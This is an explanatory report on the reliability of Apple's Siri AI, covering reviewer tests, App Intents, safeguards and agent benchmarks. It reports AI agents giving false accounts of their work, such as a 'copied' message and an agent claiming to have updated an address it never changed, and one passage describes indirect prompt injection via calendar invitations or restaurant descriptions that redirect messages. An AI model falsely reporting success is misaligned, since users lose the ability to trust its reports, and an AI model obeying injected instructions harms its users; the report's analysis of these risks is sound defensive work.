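Siri AI got the other three wrong. When the reviewer tried another of Apple's demonstrations, identifying a place from a picture on Instagram, it confused an arena in Athens, Ohio, with a museum in Athens, Georgia. It also mixed up two podcasts with similar names. When asked how many computers were in a spreadsheet of the reviewer's collection, it answered two, although the spreadsheet listed 49 and the reviewer no longer owned either of the two it named.

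### Comparisons with Gemini, ChatGPT and the old Siri

Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026) also tested the first developer beta in June, using seven everyday tasks. The hardest task was to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended by text message, check whether it was open, draft an email reply and schedule lunch. Siri AI did all this on the first try. Gemini didn't find the message or a backup invitation sent by email, and the reviewer spent five minutes going back and forth with it.

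Siri AI also did much better at planning the reviewer's day. Gemini imitated the reviewer's prose more closely and made a more convincing picture of the reviewer in Tokyo. The two did about equally well at describing the screen and following a rambling conversation. In the last task, Siri AI carried a conversation over from an iPhone to an iPad, while Gemini made its conversations available on any device with a browser.

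Three days later, Stuff's *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini* compared the two assistants' answers to ten questions. Dan Grabham, the magazine's editor, had asked ChatGPT to suggest the questions and then altered them. They included a riddle about sheep, a puzzle about the price of a bat and ball, and a trick question about who won the 2034 World Cup. Both assistants solved the puzzles and avoided the trick. But some of the puzzles are so well known that the models may have learned the answers in training.

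Siri AI gave the subway fare from Times Square to Coney Island as $2.90, while Gemini gave it as $3.00. Gemini cited an official update on the change to a $3.00 fare, so Siri AI's figure was probably out of date. In the verdict, Grabham discusses how much detail each assistant gave about the journey but does not mention the different prices.

In July, Grabham compared the assistant with another rival, ChatGPT, in Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*. ChatGPT also gave the fare as $2.90, and Grabham found the two answers on transport very similar. Comparing the answers wouldn't reveal an error that both assistants made.

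Siri AI's answers in the July article are identical to those in the June article, including the next day's temperatures in Sydney. Grabham apparently reused them, so the two articles are not evidence that Siri AI passed the same test twice. Siri AI's reply also begins by referring to the answers to "your questions", which suggests that he submitted all ten together. If so, both articles are based on a single request to Siri AI.

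A reviewer for Techlicious compared Siri AI with the old Siri for a couple of weeks in July, again on a test version. Siri AI turned on a 7:30 alarm, listed two others set for a few minutes later, and turned those on when the reviewer asked it to do the same with them. The reviewer found Siri AI a clear improvement, but wrote that a couple of its most publicized features "still fall flat".

### How many requests changed something in an app

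Most of these requests were for information. In the table, a request counts as an action if Siri AI changed or started something in an app, for example by creating a reminder, drafting an email or sending a photo. Answers, menus and generated pictures do not count.

| Test | Software | Requests or tasks | Actions | Information or new content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority | First developer beta | 7 | 2 | 5 |
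| Cult of Mac | First developer beta | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Stuff | Summer beta | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pogue's log | Public release of iOS 27 | 14 | 2 | 12 |

Only eight of the 52 requests were for actions, and none of the reviewers says that any of the eight took place in a third-party app. Both requests that Pogue quotes from his list of 125 were for information. These tests therefore provide much better evidence of how well Siri AI finds things than of how well it places orders or books tables.

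### What 125 single trials can show

Even if Siri AI had handled all 125 of Pogue's requests correctly, its true failure rate could still be above zero, with an upper limit of about 2.4% at 95% confidence. This limit assumes that each request has the same probability *p* of failing and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of 125 successes is then (1 − *p*)¹²⁵, which is 5% when *p* is about 2.4% and smaller when *p* is higher.

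A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result. When a test has no failures, the approximate upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, which for 125 trials is 2.4%. At that rate, someone who makes ten requests a day would see a failure about every four days, or about seven a month.

Siri AI did fail a few times, so the actual limit is higher. Three failures, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At 6%, the same user would see a failure more often than every other day.

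The limit is much looser for actions. The smaller tests included eight, one of which produced the incomplete shopping list. Even if all eight had succeeded, the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%.

All of these calculations assume that the test requests resemble ordinary use. Pogue's list of 125 varied requests is a good way to discover what Siri AI can do, and Christoffel (2026) recommends it for that purpose in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. But many people make the same few kinds of request repeatedly. Christoffel, for example, had long used Siri mainly for reminders, timers, music and, when driving, messages.

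A score on a fixed list can greatly understate how often a person sees failures. If timers fail half the time on someone's Watch, and eight of that person's ten daily requests are for timers, the person would see about four failures a day. On a list of 125 requests with only two timers, the same fault would cause about one failure, and Siri AI would still score 99% if every other request succeeded.

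In January 2025, before Siri AI existed, the Mac software developer Paul Kafasis asked the old Siri who had won each of the 58 Super Bowls played by then, and it got 20 right. Because he asked about every game, he could not have picked only questions that Siri was likely to get right or wrong.

Other people then tried their own sports questions. Mantia (2025), in *Siri Will Never Win the Super Bowl*, refused to believe that such questions represent how most people use Siri. This is a good objection to using a trivia score to measure everyday reliability, but Siri should still give the right answer when someone asks who won a game, even if people rarely ask.

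A count of right and wrong answers also treats all failures alike. Daring Fireball's *Siri Is Super Dumb and Getting Dumber* (2025) describes asking two versions of the old Siri about a high school basketball championship in North Dakota. One offered a list of links, which the article calls "good enough", and the other gave a plausible but wrong answer. A strict scorer would mark both as failures, although only the wrong answer would mislead the user.

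### Why one attempt per request cannot measure consistency

If Siri AI fails five of the 125 requests, it may fail those five every time, or every request may have a 4% chance of failing. The score fits both explanations equally well.

Running the list again would help to tell the two cases apart. In the first case, the same five requests would fail. In the second, about five requests would fail, but probably different ones, since the chance that at least one of the original five would fail again is only about 18%. For this reason, researchers who study assistants that operate apps sometimes run each task several times.

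Pogue changed the wording of his second request for a photo, so it was not a repeat in this sense. The Cult of Mac reviewer changed the artist. Heer came closer to repeating requests exactly in Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, where he tried requests from an old Siri demonstration on the first developer build of iOS 27. Siri AI easily found a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, which the old Siri had always got wrong for him. But one restaurant request gave him different results on different attempts. That is direct evidence of inconsistency, although it comes from a single request on software that Apple has since updated many times.

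### How a good score can coexist with the complaints

Pogue tested Siri AI with his own accounts and voice. Some faults seem to affect particular phones, such as the repeated error reported in *Siri AI broken*. If one phone in 50 had such a fault, a reviewer with one phone would have a 98% chance of never seeing it, no matter how many requests were on the list.

A week after Pogue published his results, davep wrote that timers and reminders failed on his Watch more often than not. Both accounts could be accurate, because Pogue's log includes only one request that he says he made through his Watch. He asked for his flight time, and the request worked.

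Siri AI's reliability may also depend on where people use it. podfeet calls it "very hit or miss" on walks. Reviewers often test an assistant with the phone unlocked in their hand and a good connection, while someone walking may be speaking to a Watch, with the phone locked in a pocket and a weaker signal.

Scores can also hide delays. Cult of Mac counts the song request as a success because the music eventually played, and a timer that started 20 seconds after the request would also count as one.

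Users can notice even a low failure rate. Siri could fail a user seven times a month and still get a perfect score on Pogue's list, and those failures could easily feel like the "trend" that Persaud describes.

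## How Siri AI carries out an action in another company's app

Suppose someone asks Siri AI, "Reorder my last dinner and tell Sam when it will arrive." Siri AI depends on actions that the delivery app's developer has written for it, because it cannot open the app and press its buttons. It has to choose the right action, work out which dinner and which Sam the user means, and carry the arrival time from the delivery app to a messaging app.

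### What a developer declares

Developers describe what an app can do through App Intents, a framework that Apple has offered since iOS 16. Apple's documentation for the framework, *App Intents*, defines an "intent" as an action, such as playing a song. An "entity" is an item that an action can refer to, such as the song, and an "enum" is a fixed set of choices. An intent can also have parameters, the details it needs before it can run.

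The developer of a delivery app might declare a "reorder" intent with two parameters, a past order and an address. Each past order would be an entity with a restaurant, a list of dishes, a price and a date. The developer could use an enum for the choice between delivery and pickup.

When the developer builds the app, the compiler generates the information that Siri needs to find these intents and entities. Siri AI's model chooses the action and fills in the parameters, and then the delivery company's code places the order. If the model fills in the wrong meal, that code can work correctly and still order the wrong meal.

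### What worked before the preview

The old Siri would have struggled with the second half of the dinner request, because the meaning of "it" depends on the earlier mention of the dinner. In Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT* (30 September 2026), former Siri researcher Nikola Mrkšić says Siri seemed to lose the subject of follow-up questions because Apple had built it for a very different era of AI, not necessarily because it had misheard.

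Siri AI's language models are better suited to follow-up questions, but until November Apple still restricted which actions they could run. An action had to fit a schema, Apple's template for a common operation such as creating a note or deleting photos. Apple groups schemas into domains, such as photos or messages.

The restriction frustrated developers. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, zulfishah (2026) described an app that could create a tag and add it to a contact, and asked whether Siri could use those actions without a matching schema. Another post in the thread pointed out that Apple's sample hiking app had the same problem. Users could not ask Siri to pick a trail because trails fit none of Apple's domains.

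According to a later post, Apple's engineers repeatedly said in a question session that Siri could find an app's entities without a schema but could run only actions that had one. Siri AI might therefore have found last Friday's curry in a delivery app but been unable to reorder it.

The same post suggested that a developer could get around the restriction by building a separate AI agent into the app and letting Siri send it messages, since sending a message did fit a schema. The poster had not tried this, and it would have added a second model that could also misunderstand the request.

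Reading information from apps did not work for everyone either. In July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that two testers had got Siri AI to read the remaining battery charge from their electric cars' apps. Lovejoy's colleague Fernando Silva tried it with his own car and failed. The app for Silva's car may not have offered the information, so Siri AI may not have been at fault.

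### What the preview adds

With the preview, a delivery app no longer has to make "reorder" fit one of Apple's templates.

In the announcement quoted by Tsai, Apple also says that Siri AI can now bring up any entity in Spotlight's semantic index, which finds items by meaning as well as by exact words, and that it was previously limited to entities that fit a schema. This is hard to reconcile with what Apple's engineers reportedly told developers in June, so finding custom entities may have been less dependable than the forum post implied.

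The third addition is skills, which are ordinary text files in which developers write instructions for requests that need several actions. *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) quotes Apple's advice to include which intent to use for each step, the order of the steps, how to tell similar intents or entities apart, and "what not to do". A skill for the delivery app might define dinner as any order placed after 4 p.m. and instruct Siri AI to check that the restaurant is open and never to change the address.

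Viticci also examined the beta's code to see how Siri AI uses these files. Its planner, which works out the steps, first gets the names and short descriptions of the available skills. It loads a skill's full instructions only when it needs them. Siri AI could therefore fail to load a developer's instructions, however good they are, because the short description does not seem to match the request.

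In Apple's example of a complex request, which closely resembles the dinner order, a user asks Siri to send "my favorite sneakers" to their partner through a messaging app. Siri finds the sneakers among the user's favorites in one app, works out who the partner is, finds that person in Contacts and sends the details. Apple has also begun adding the new abilities to 15 of its own apps, and the first 27.3 beta includes three skills that Apple wrote.

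Users often won't need to name the app. Mayo, quoted by Tsai, gives the example of someone waiting for a ride that is tracked in a Live Activity, an updating display on the iPhone. If the person asks to change the ride address, Siri will identify which app they mean.

Each app may be able to offer Siri only about 40 actions, according to TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of a podcast discussion. In the same discussion, Matthew Cassinelli, an expert on Apple's automation app Shortcuts, advised developers to look for candidate actions in an app's menu bar and start with those people are likely to want from Siri.

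### From the spoken request to the chosen action

Apple has not published the causes of the failures that reviewers and owners reported, but we can infer from its documentation where each kind could arise in the dinner request. The real system may combine some of these stages or run them in a different order.

First, the right device has to wake up. A failure at this step could explain Persaud's silences and the confusion between her Watch and her iPhone. The user would normally notice either problem at once. If the wrong device answers, it can also cause problems later, for example when an iPad answers but only the iPhone has the delivery app.

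Siri AI then has to turn the speech into text. If the result is nonsense, Siri AI will probably ask again or refuse, and the user will notice. A plausible mistake is more dangerous. If Siri AI transcribes "Sam" as "Pam" and the user knows a Pam, the message can go to the wrong person even if every later stage works correctly. Speakers whose accents Siri AI handles badly would face this risk more often.

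Next, the model chooses an app and an action. *Secure your app* (2026), a talk from Apple's June developer conference, describes the available intents as a toolbox from which the model picks. Developers can also record how people use an app's actions, and Apple's software uses these records to predict what those people will do next.

The user can see when Siri AI refuses a request. It should refuse if the delivery app offers no reorder action, but it may also refuse when the action exists, as it sometimes did with podfeet's Telegram messages.

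Siri AI could also choose the wrong app without giving any sign of it. Someone with two delivery apps may have ordered the meal through one, while Siri AI looks only in the other. Gemini made a similar mistake when it put Singh's task in Google Tasks instead of TickTick. Letting people leave out the app's name saves them effort but removes a detail that would have prevented this error.

Siri AI also has to plan for both parts of the request. If it drops the second, dinner arrives but nobody tells Sam. The user would notice only if Siri AI's reply made the omission clear, or when Sam asked where the food was.

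### Identifying the order and getting approval

If a user asks for "my last dinner", Siri AI could order the wrong meal. Suppose the user ordered a curry on Monday evening and a sandwich at lunch on Tuesday. An action that repeats the latest order would order the sandwich. If the delivery app had not yet added Monday's curry to the Spotlight index, Siri AI might find the previous week's pizza instead. Either mistake would be a silent failure, like the incomplete shopping list, unless Siri AI named the meal before ordering it.

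If a user asks to message "Sam," the name may match several contacts. Siri AI can ask which one the user means, or it can guess from recent messages. Guessing can save time, but a message about when dinner will be ready could go to a former colleague by mistake, and the sender might not find out until the colleague replies.

Siri AI also has to check whether the phone is locked. In the June talk, Apple advises developers not to make actions with significant risk available from the lock screen. This check could cause the prompts to unlock the phone that podfeet found unpredictable. Those prompts are visible and take a few seconds to deal with. A check that was too lax would be harder to notice. Anyone who picked up the phone could order food, and the owner might learn of it from a bank statement.

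Siri AI may then ask the user to approve the order. According to the talk, a risk evaluation system rates the risk based on the current state of the device and fixed information about the action. If the risk is high, the user has to confirm. If the user declines, the app's code does not run.

A confirmation prompt can reveal an error the user would otherwise miss, but only if it includes the detail that is wrong. "Place this order?" would not help a user who was about to get the sandwich. "Reorder one green curry from Thai Garden for $24, delivered to your office?" would let the user spot a wrong meal, a wrong price or an old address. The message to Sam needs its own check, because approving the order doesn't confirm which Sam will receive the message.

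### Running the order and telling Sam

Once the user approves, the delivery app's code contacts the company's servers. The request may still fail, for example because the restaurant has closed or the user's card has expired. The app can then pass an error back to Siri AI. Apple's *App Intents updates* lists ways to make that error informative, such as writing a description of what went wrong or using ready-made errors for a missing permission or a problem the user has to fix. If the developer does neither, the user may get the sort of vague "something went wrong" message that people reported in the autumn.

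A lost connection can cause a worse problem. If the company receives a dinner order but its reply doesn't reach the phone, Siri AI reports an error even though the order went through, and the user may ask again and end up with two dinners.

Developers can reduce this risk. Apple's framework lets them run an action for longer in the background, report its progress and distinguish a timeout from a deliberate cancellation. The delivery company can also set its servers to flag an identical order placed within a few minutes of the first.

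Siri AI next needs the arrival time, which the reorder action has to return in a form that other software can use. Apple lets apps convert their entities into standard types. WWDC Notes' *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), which covers another June session, describes apps working together by exporting and importing entities. If the delivery app returns only "order confirmed", Siri AI has to look for the time elsewhere, ask the user or leave it out. It might also give a time from another source, such as the email about the previous order, and Sam would have no reason to doubt it.

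Siri AI could still refuse to send the message, so dinner would be on its way without Sam knowing. Even a correct message can go out of date. If Siri AI tells Sam that dinner will arrive at 7:30 and the driver then gets stuck in traffic, the delivery app will show a later time, but Sam will still expect dinner at 7:30.

Finally, Siri AI reports what happened. "Done" is a poor reply to a request with two parts, because the user can't tell whether it covers the order, the message or both. The reply can also be false, like the "copied" message that one summer tester saw. A false report of success may be the most harmful failure at this stage, because it gives the user no reason to check.

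Each additional stage also adds a chance of failure. If each of the nine stages worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request would succeed about 91% of the time. Someone who made it once a week would see four or five failures a year. The actual rates are unknown and will differ between stages, but an assistant can do well on simple requests and noticeably worse on one with this many stages.

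### Who controls the safeguards

Apple's software applies some safeguards automatically, but others exist only if the app's developer adds them.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the app offers | Developer | Always; Siri AI can use only the actions an app offers |
| Requiring an unlocked device | Apple's system and the developer | Automatically for some actions; the developer can configure it |
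| Confirmation based on risk | Apple's system | When the system rates the risk as high |
| Confirmation written into the app | Developer | Optional; the developer can limit it to certain conditions |
| Confirmation for shared or public items | Developer, by identifying those items | Optional |
| Clarifying questions | Siri AI, with guidance from the developer's skills | When a request is ambiguous and Siri AI recognizes this |
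| Undo | Developer | Optional |

Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a short answer on its developer site, confirms that the system and developers share control over unlocking and confirmation. The system triggers these checks according to risk, and developers can configure them for certain situations. Schemas supply some of the defaults. For instance, Apple notes in sample code from the June talk that an action using its schema for deleting photos requires authentication unless the developer changes this.

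Users have less control. They can answer a clarifying question, refuse a confirmation or switch back to Siri Classic. If neither Apple's system nor the developer requires approval, users have no chance to refuse the action.

The preview makes the risk ratings harder to predict. In June, Apple told developers that an action gets its risk information automatically when it adopts a schema. Deleting photos, for example, counts as destructive. But the preview is mainly meant to allow actions without schemas, so a custom "reorder" action has no schema from which to inherit a rating. Apple may rate these actions in another way. Until developers know how, the safe choice is to add a confirmation to the app.

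According to TWiT's summary, destructive actions "always prompt for confirmation". Apple's engineer made a weaker claim, that the system is "more likely" to ask for confirmation of high-risk actions. Even TWiT's version would not guarantee a prompt before a purchase, because buying dinner isn't destructive in the way that deleting a photo is.

Apple does regard purchases as risky. The talk uses an imaginary social network for tea drinkers, whose AI agent can order tea, and the engineer wants the agent to ask the user every time before spending money. However, that agent runs inside the app, and the app's developer has to add the confirmation step. The example is good advice for developers of delivery apps, but it doesn't establish that Siri AI will ask before ordering food.

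Developers also have to decide where to put a rule such as "never order without asking." They could write it in a skill, but a skill is guidance for a language model, which may not follow it correctly. A confirmation step in the app's code runs every time the code reaches that point. Apple calls this second kind of protection deterministic and recommends it as the baseline because developers can more easily check what it guarantees.

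Such protections matter most when someone is trying to mislead the assistant. Apple devotes much of the talk to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a calendar invitation. The instructions may change the details of an action, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker, or make the model choose a different action. In the dinner request, an attacker could hide instructions in a restaurant's description or an earlier message in the conversation with Sam.

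Apple's engineer calls the problem "an active research area" and speaks of reducing the risk, not eliminating it. One partial defense is to mark outside text as untrusted before the model reads it, though an attacker may find wording that defeats the marking. Apple used some of the methods in the talk when it designed Siri AI, but the engineer doesn't say which. None of the autumn's complaints describes such an attack.

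Choosing which actions to offer is the developer's most dependable safeguard, because Siri AI can't misuse an action it doesn't have. A delivery company, for example, could let Siri AI fill a basket but have the customer pay on the app's own checkout screen. But the choice can be awkward. Anders Borum, a developer quoted by Tsai, sometimes wants one version of an action for Shortcuts and another for Siri AI, and would like a way to offer an action only to Siri AI.

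### Limits of the preview and developers' first reactions

The preview covers the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro, as EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026) also reported. Apple's announcement does not list the Watch, although several of the worst complaints involve one. Developers who test on a phone may therefore see few of the problems that podfeet and davep had when speaking to a Watch.

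Developers also face restrictions in the European Union, according to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026). This fits Apple's decision in June to withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU at first. Rui Carmo, a blogger quoted by Tsai, saw no hope of using Siri AI on iOS in the EU and found the announcement "vaguely insulting".

Radar Digital also reports an age limit, daily limits on use and future charges for extra use. Two weeks later, *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the second beta had added daily limits on AI use, tied to the tiers of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service. Both reports describe test software, and Apple could change the terms before the public release.

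A daily limit could affect reliability as well as cost. If requests to apps count toward the limit, Siri AI might place the dinner order and then reach the limit before it messages Sam. Without a clear notice, users would get another refusal they could not explain. This would tend to happen late in the day, to the people who use Siri AI most.

Developers can test their apps' connections to Siri AI with the matching beta of Xcode, Apple's programming software, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases Xcode 27.3 Beta With Three New Features* (2026). Apple also provides tools for checking that intents, entities and searches work correctly. With these, developers can confirm that a reorder action places the right order when it receives the right details. But to find out whether Siri AI supplies those details when a tired person mumbles the request, they have to try many wordings many times. Apple's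 announcement directs them to guidance on evaluating an app's experience with Siri AI.

The first reactions were mostly enthusiastic. Steve Troughton-Smith said Apple had built "exactly what I was looking for", and Greg Pierce had not expected these connections before Apple's next developer conference. Jordan Morgan was glad that developers no longer had to fit their apps into Apple's categories. Tsai collected these comments by 11 November, eight days into the preview. They concern what developers can now build, and none includes a count of how often Siri AI chose the right action or completed it.

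## Controlled experiments on assistants that operate apps

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of Siri AI. Pogue's test of 125 requests comes closest, but he tried each one once and judged the answers himself.

In a controlled test, researchers start every attempt from the same state, decide beforehand what counts as success, and ideally run each task several times. They have done such tests on other AI agents that call software functions or operate apps. The results can't establish Siri AI's failure rate, but they suggest which of its reported problems are common in systems of this kind.

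### An imaginary store and a test from Apple

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at an imaginary online store and an imaginary airline. An AI agent can call functions to look up or change orders and reservations, while a second AI model plays the customer. There are 115 tasks for the store and 50 for the airline.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. Under the store's rules and prices, the only correct outcome is for the agent to return the bottle and change nothing else. The agent must also tell her how much she would save each way. A program compares the store's database with the correct outcome, so the score doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. However, an agent that broke the store's policy by returning the bottle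 without asking the customer to confirm would still pass.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 test, succeeded in 61% of attempts at the store and 35% at the airline. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures at the store. In 55% of them, GPT-4o supplied a wrong detail to a function or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. It usually chose the right kind of function, but might then exchange a lamp for the wrong one. It made the wrong decision in another 25% of the failures and completed only part of the request in 19%.

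*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a similar test from researchers at Apple, gave models tools that depend on one another, so that one may work only after another has changed a setting. It also used a simulated user, and checked progress at milestones during each task as well as at the end. Even the best models had trouble with these dependencies, with requests that lacked necessary information, and with converting everyday expressions into the exact form a tool needs, as an assistant must do when someone says "next Friday" and a calendar needs a date.

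### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). It is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. For example, suppose a request works in four out of five attempts and *k* is 3. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 80% would give 51%, but that method tends to overestimate consistency when there are few attempts.

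An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where people can test several solutions and keep one that works. It is less useful for an assistant that orders dinner, because the user can't have it place three orders and keep the correct one.

The two measures can rank assistants in opposite ways. The assistants in this table both succeed 90% of the time:

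| Assistant | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks in ten always work and one never does | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Every task works nine times in ten | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |

Real agents usually fall between these extremes. At the imaginary store, GPT-4o had an average success rate of 61% and a pass^8 of just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally likely to work, and 61% if each task had either always worked or always failed. The agent could therefore do some tasks reliably, but completed others only some of the time.

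### Repeated tests of newer models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times. The tasks were 165 general errands, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. GPT-4o's 35% score on the airline tasks in 2024 therefore partly reflected errors in the test.

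Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general errands. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to be separate from accuracy, so a model that fails a task all five times counts as perfectly consistent on it. The score also rewards an agent for taking the same steps each time, which many users wouldn't care about.

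Most models coped well when the researchers made some tools fail or changed the format of the data. But many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The latest models were generally only modestly better at this. A similar weakness could explain why Siri AI found Nick's note only when he used its exact title.

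The airline tasks also included rules about money and privacy. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5 try tasks in ordinary desktop software ten times each. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so its results were inconsistent on about 42%.

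In a separate comparison with three attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a 70% success rate and succeeded all three times on 61% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 70% on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 35% of them. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it failed repeatedly. Cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the share of tasks on which it succeeded all three times from 61% to 56%.

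*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), published in October, includes the newer GPT-6 Astra, though its tasks involve analyzing data instead of operating apps. GPT-6 Astra was completely consistent on tasks where the right decision was to stop, getting each one right on either all three attempts or none. Tasks that called for changing course were much harder. Of 13 agents, 11 got none of these tasks right on all three attempts, and the best agent got only 11% of them right on all three.

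### Tests on phones

Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built the test most like using Siri AI, *iOSWorld*. It has 26 imitation apps on a simulated iPhone, filled with the data of a fictional owner, Jordan Avery. The data are connected, so a meal Jordan ordered in one app also appears as a charge in the banking app and a receipt in the email app.

Agents tried each of 133 tasks once, with a limit of 50 steps. Some tasks, such as booking a table, involved a single app. Others needed as many as eight apps, or required the agent to work out something about Jordan, such as the most common route in the ride app. Another AI model judged the results from the screenshots. It agreed with human judges on 89% of the 128 attempts they also checked, so the scores are approximate.

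The best agent overall, based on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 26% of the tasks when it could see only the screen. It completed 52% when it also received a list of the buttons and labels on the screen, but an ordinary consumer's agent would not have that list. With the list, it completed 82% of single-app tasks but only 37% of those that involved several apps. The leading companies' models ran out of steps in just over half of their failures. In some others, the agent stopped too soon. For example, GPT-5.4 correctly reported the fare and arrival time of a ride but never pressed the button to request it.

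These agents mostly operated apps by tapping and swiping, which Siri AI does not do. But Jang and colleagues also gave one of the weaker models, Qwen3.5, specific functions for each app, such as logging a meal or sending a payment, similar to those developers provide through App Intents. With everything else unchanged, the model's success rate rose from 13% to 25%. When it tried to book a table by tapping through the restaurant app, it got stuck in a filter menu until it ran out of steps. With the functions, it made the booking in 17 steps. Apple's approach may therefore avoid many of the problems agents have with screens, but the model in this experiment still failed three out of four tasks.

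Success rates also depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists what appear to be success rates of 76% to 89% for GPT-5 mini on samples from five phone benchmarks. The newer GPT-5.4 Mini's best success rate on iOSWorld was 26%.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents respect wishes that users don't state. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should leave active projects alone and check that backups exist. The study used 205 scenarios based on 303 actions from Shortcuts, with an AI model simulating the phone. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48% of scenarios. Its 52% failure rate overstates how often agents would fail in everyday use, because the study included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

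Researchers often use imitation apps because real ones are hard to test fairly. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) explains that advertisements, recommendations and updates can make the same task look different from one day to the next. Researchers also usually can't inspect a commercial app's database to check whether an action worked. However, updates may have only a modest effect on average. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a test with 80 Chinese apps, reports that two months of updates changed agents' scores by no more than 5%.

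### Spoken requests

Most of these tests used typed instructions, but *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks converted into spoken conversations. The systems succeeded on 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and American accents, and on 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and varied accents.

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing, but much of its lead over the voice systems may come from having time to reason before it answers, rather than from using text. A voice system has to reply almost at once. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, completed 54%, only slightly more than the best voice system with clear audio.

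Accents affected some systems much more than others. On the store tasks, varied accents reduced xAI's success rate from 48% to 30%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The voices were artificial, so these figures are only indicative, but they lend some support to the complaint that Siri AI fails to register some accents.

Ray and colleagues also observed failures much like those that Siri AI's users reported. Under realistic conditions, Google's system did not respond to nearly a third of what users said. In one conversation, an agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", without having changed anything.

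The tasks came from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which includes problems that the customer has to help solve, for example by changing a setting. Agents did much worse when they had to guide the customer than when they could do everything themselves. Siri AI also depends on its user when it asks them to unlock the phone or choose between two contacts.

*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer voice systems on 144 scenarios, running each at least five times over a simulated noisy telephone line. The most successful, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast, completed 49% of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 averaged 43%, with a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but only a 21% chance of succeeding all three times. Across all five systems, about one in six of the details that callers gave to prove their identity was received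 incorrectly.

| Experiment | Tasks | Attempts per task | How researchers scored it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 165 customer-service tasks | At least 3 | Final database and information given to the customer | GPT-4o: 61% at the store, 35% at the airline |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Tasks in desktop software | 10 for GPT-5 | A checking program for each task | GPT-5: 78% at least once, 36% every time |
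| Jang and colleagues | 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone | 1 | AI judge | Claude Opus 4.6: 52% overall, 37% across several apps |
| Ray and colleagues | 278 spoken tasks | 1, or 2 for the store | Final database and an AI check of what the agent told the user | 26% to 38% in realistic audio |
| Bhosale and colleagues | 144 spoken scenarios | At least 5 | Final state, and an AI judge for some tasks | Best system: 49% |

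### How errors add up across a skill

If a skill has four steps, as the dinner order might, and each step independently works 98% of the time, the whole skill works 92% of the time (0.98⁴). At 95% per step, it works only 81% of the time. For the skill to work 99% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.75% of the time.

Multiplying in this way can be too pessimistic if the steps share a cause of failure. Suppose the only cause of failure were a lost connection, which stopped all four steps at once 2% of the time. Each step would then work 98% of the time, and so would the whole skill.

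Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also overestimate how often a whole request succeeds. A developer who tests each action separately, with a short request and the correct details, may find that it works 98% of the time. The same action may fail more often in the middle of a longer request, where the model has more information to process. An accurate calculation uses each step's success rate after the earlier steps have succeeded, which requires testing the whole sequence.

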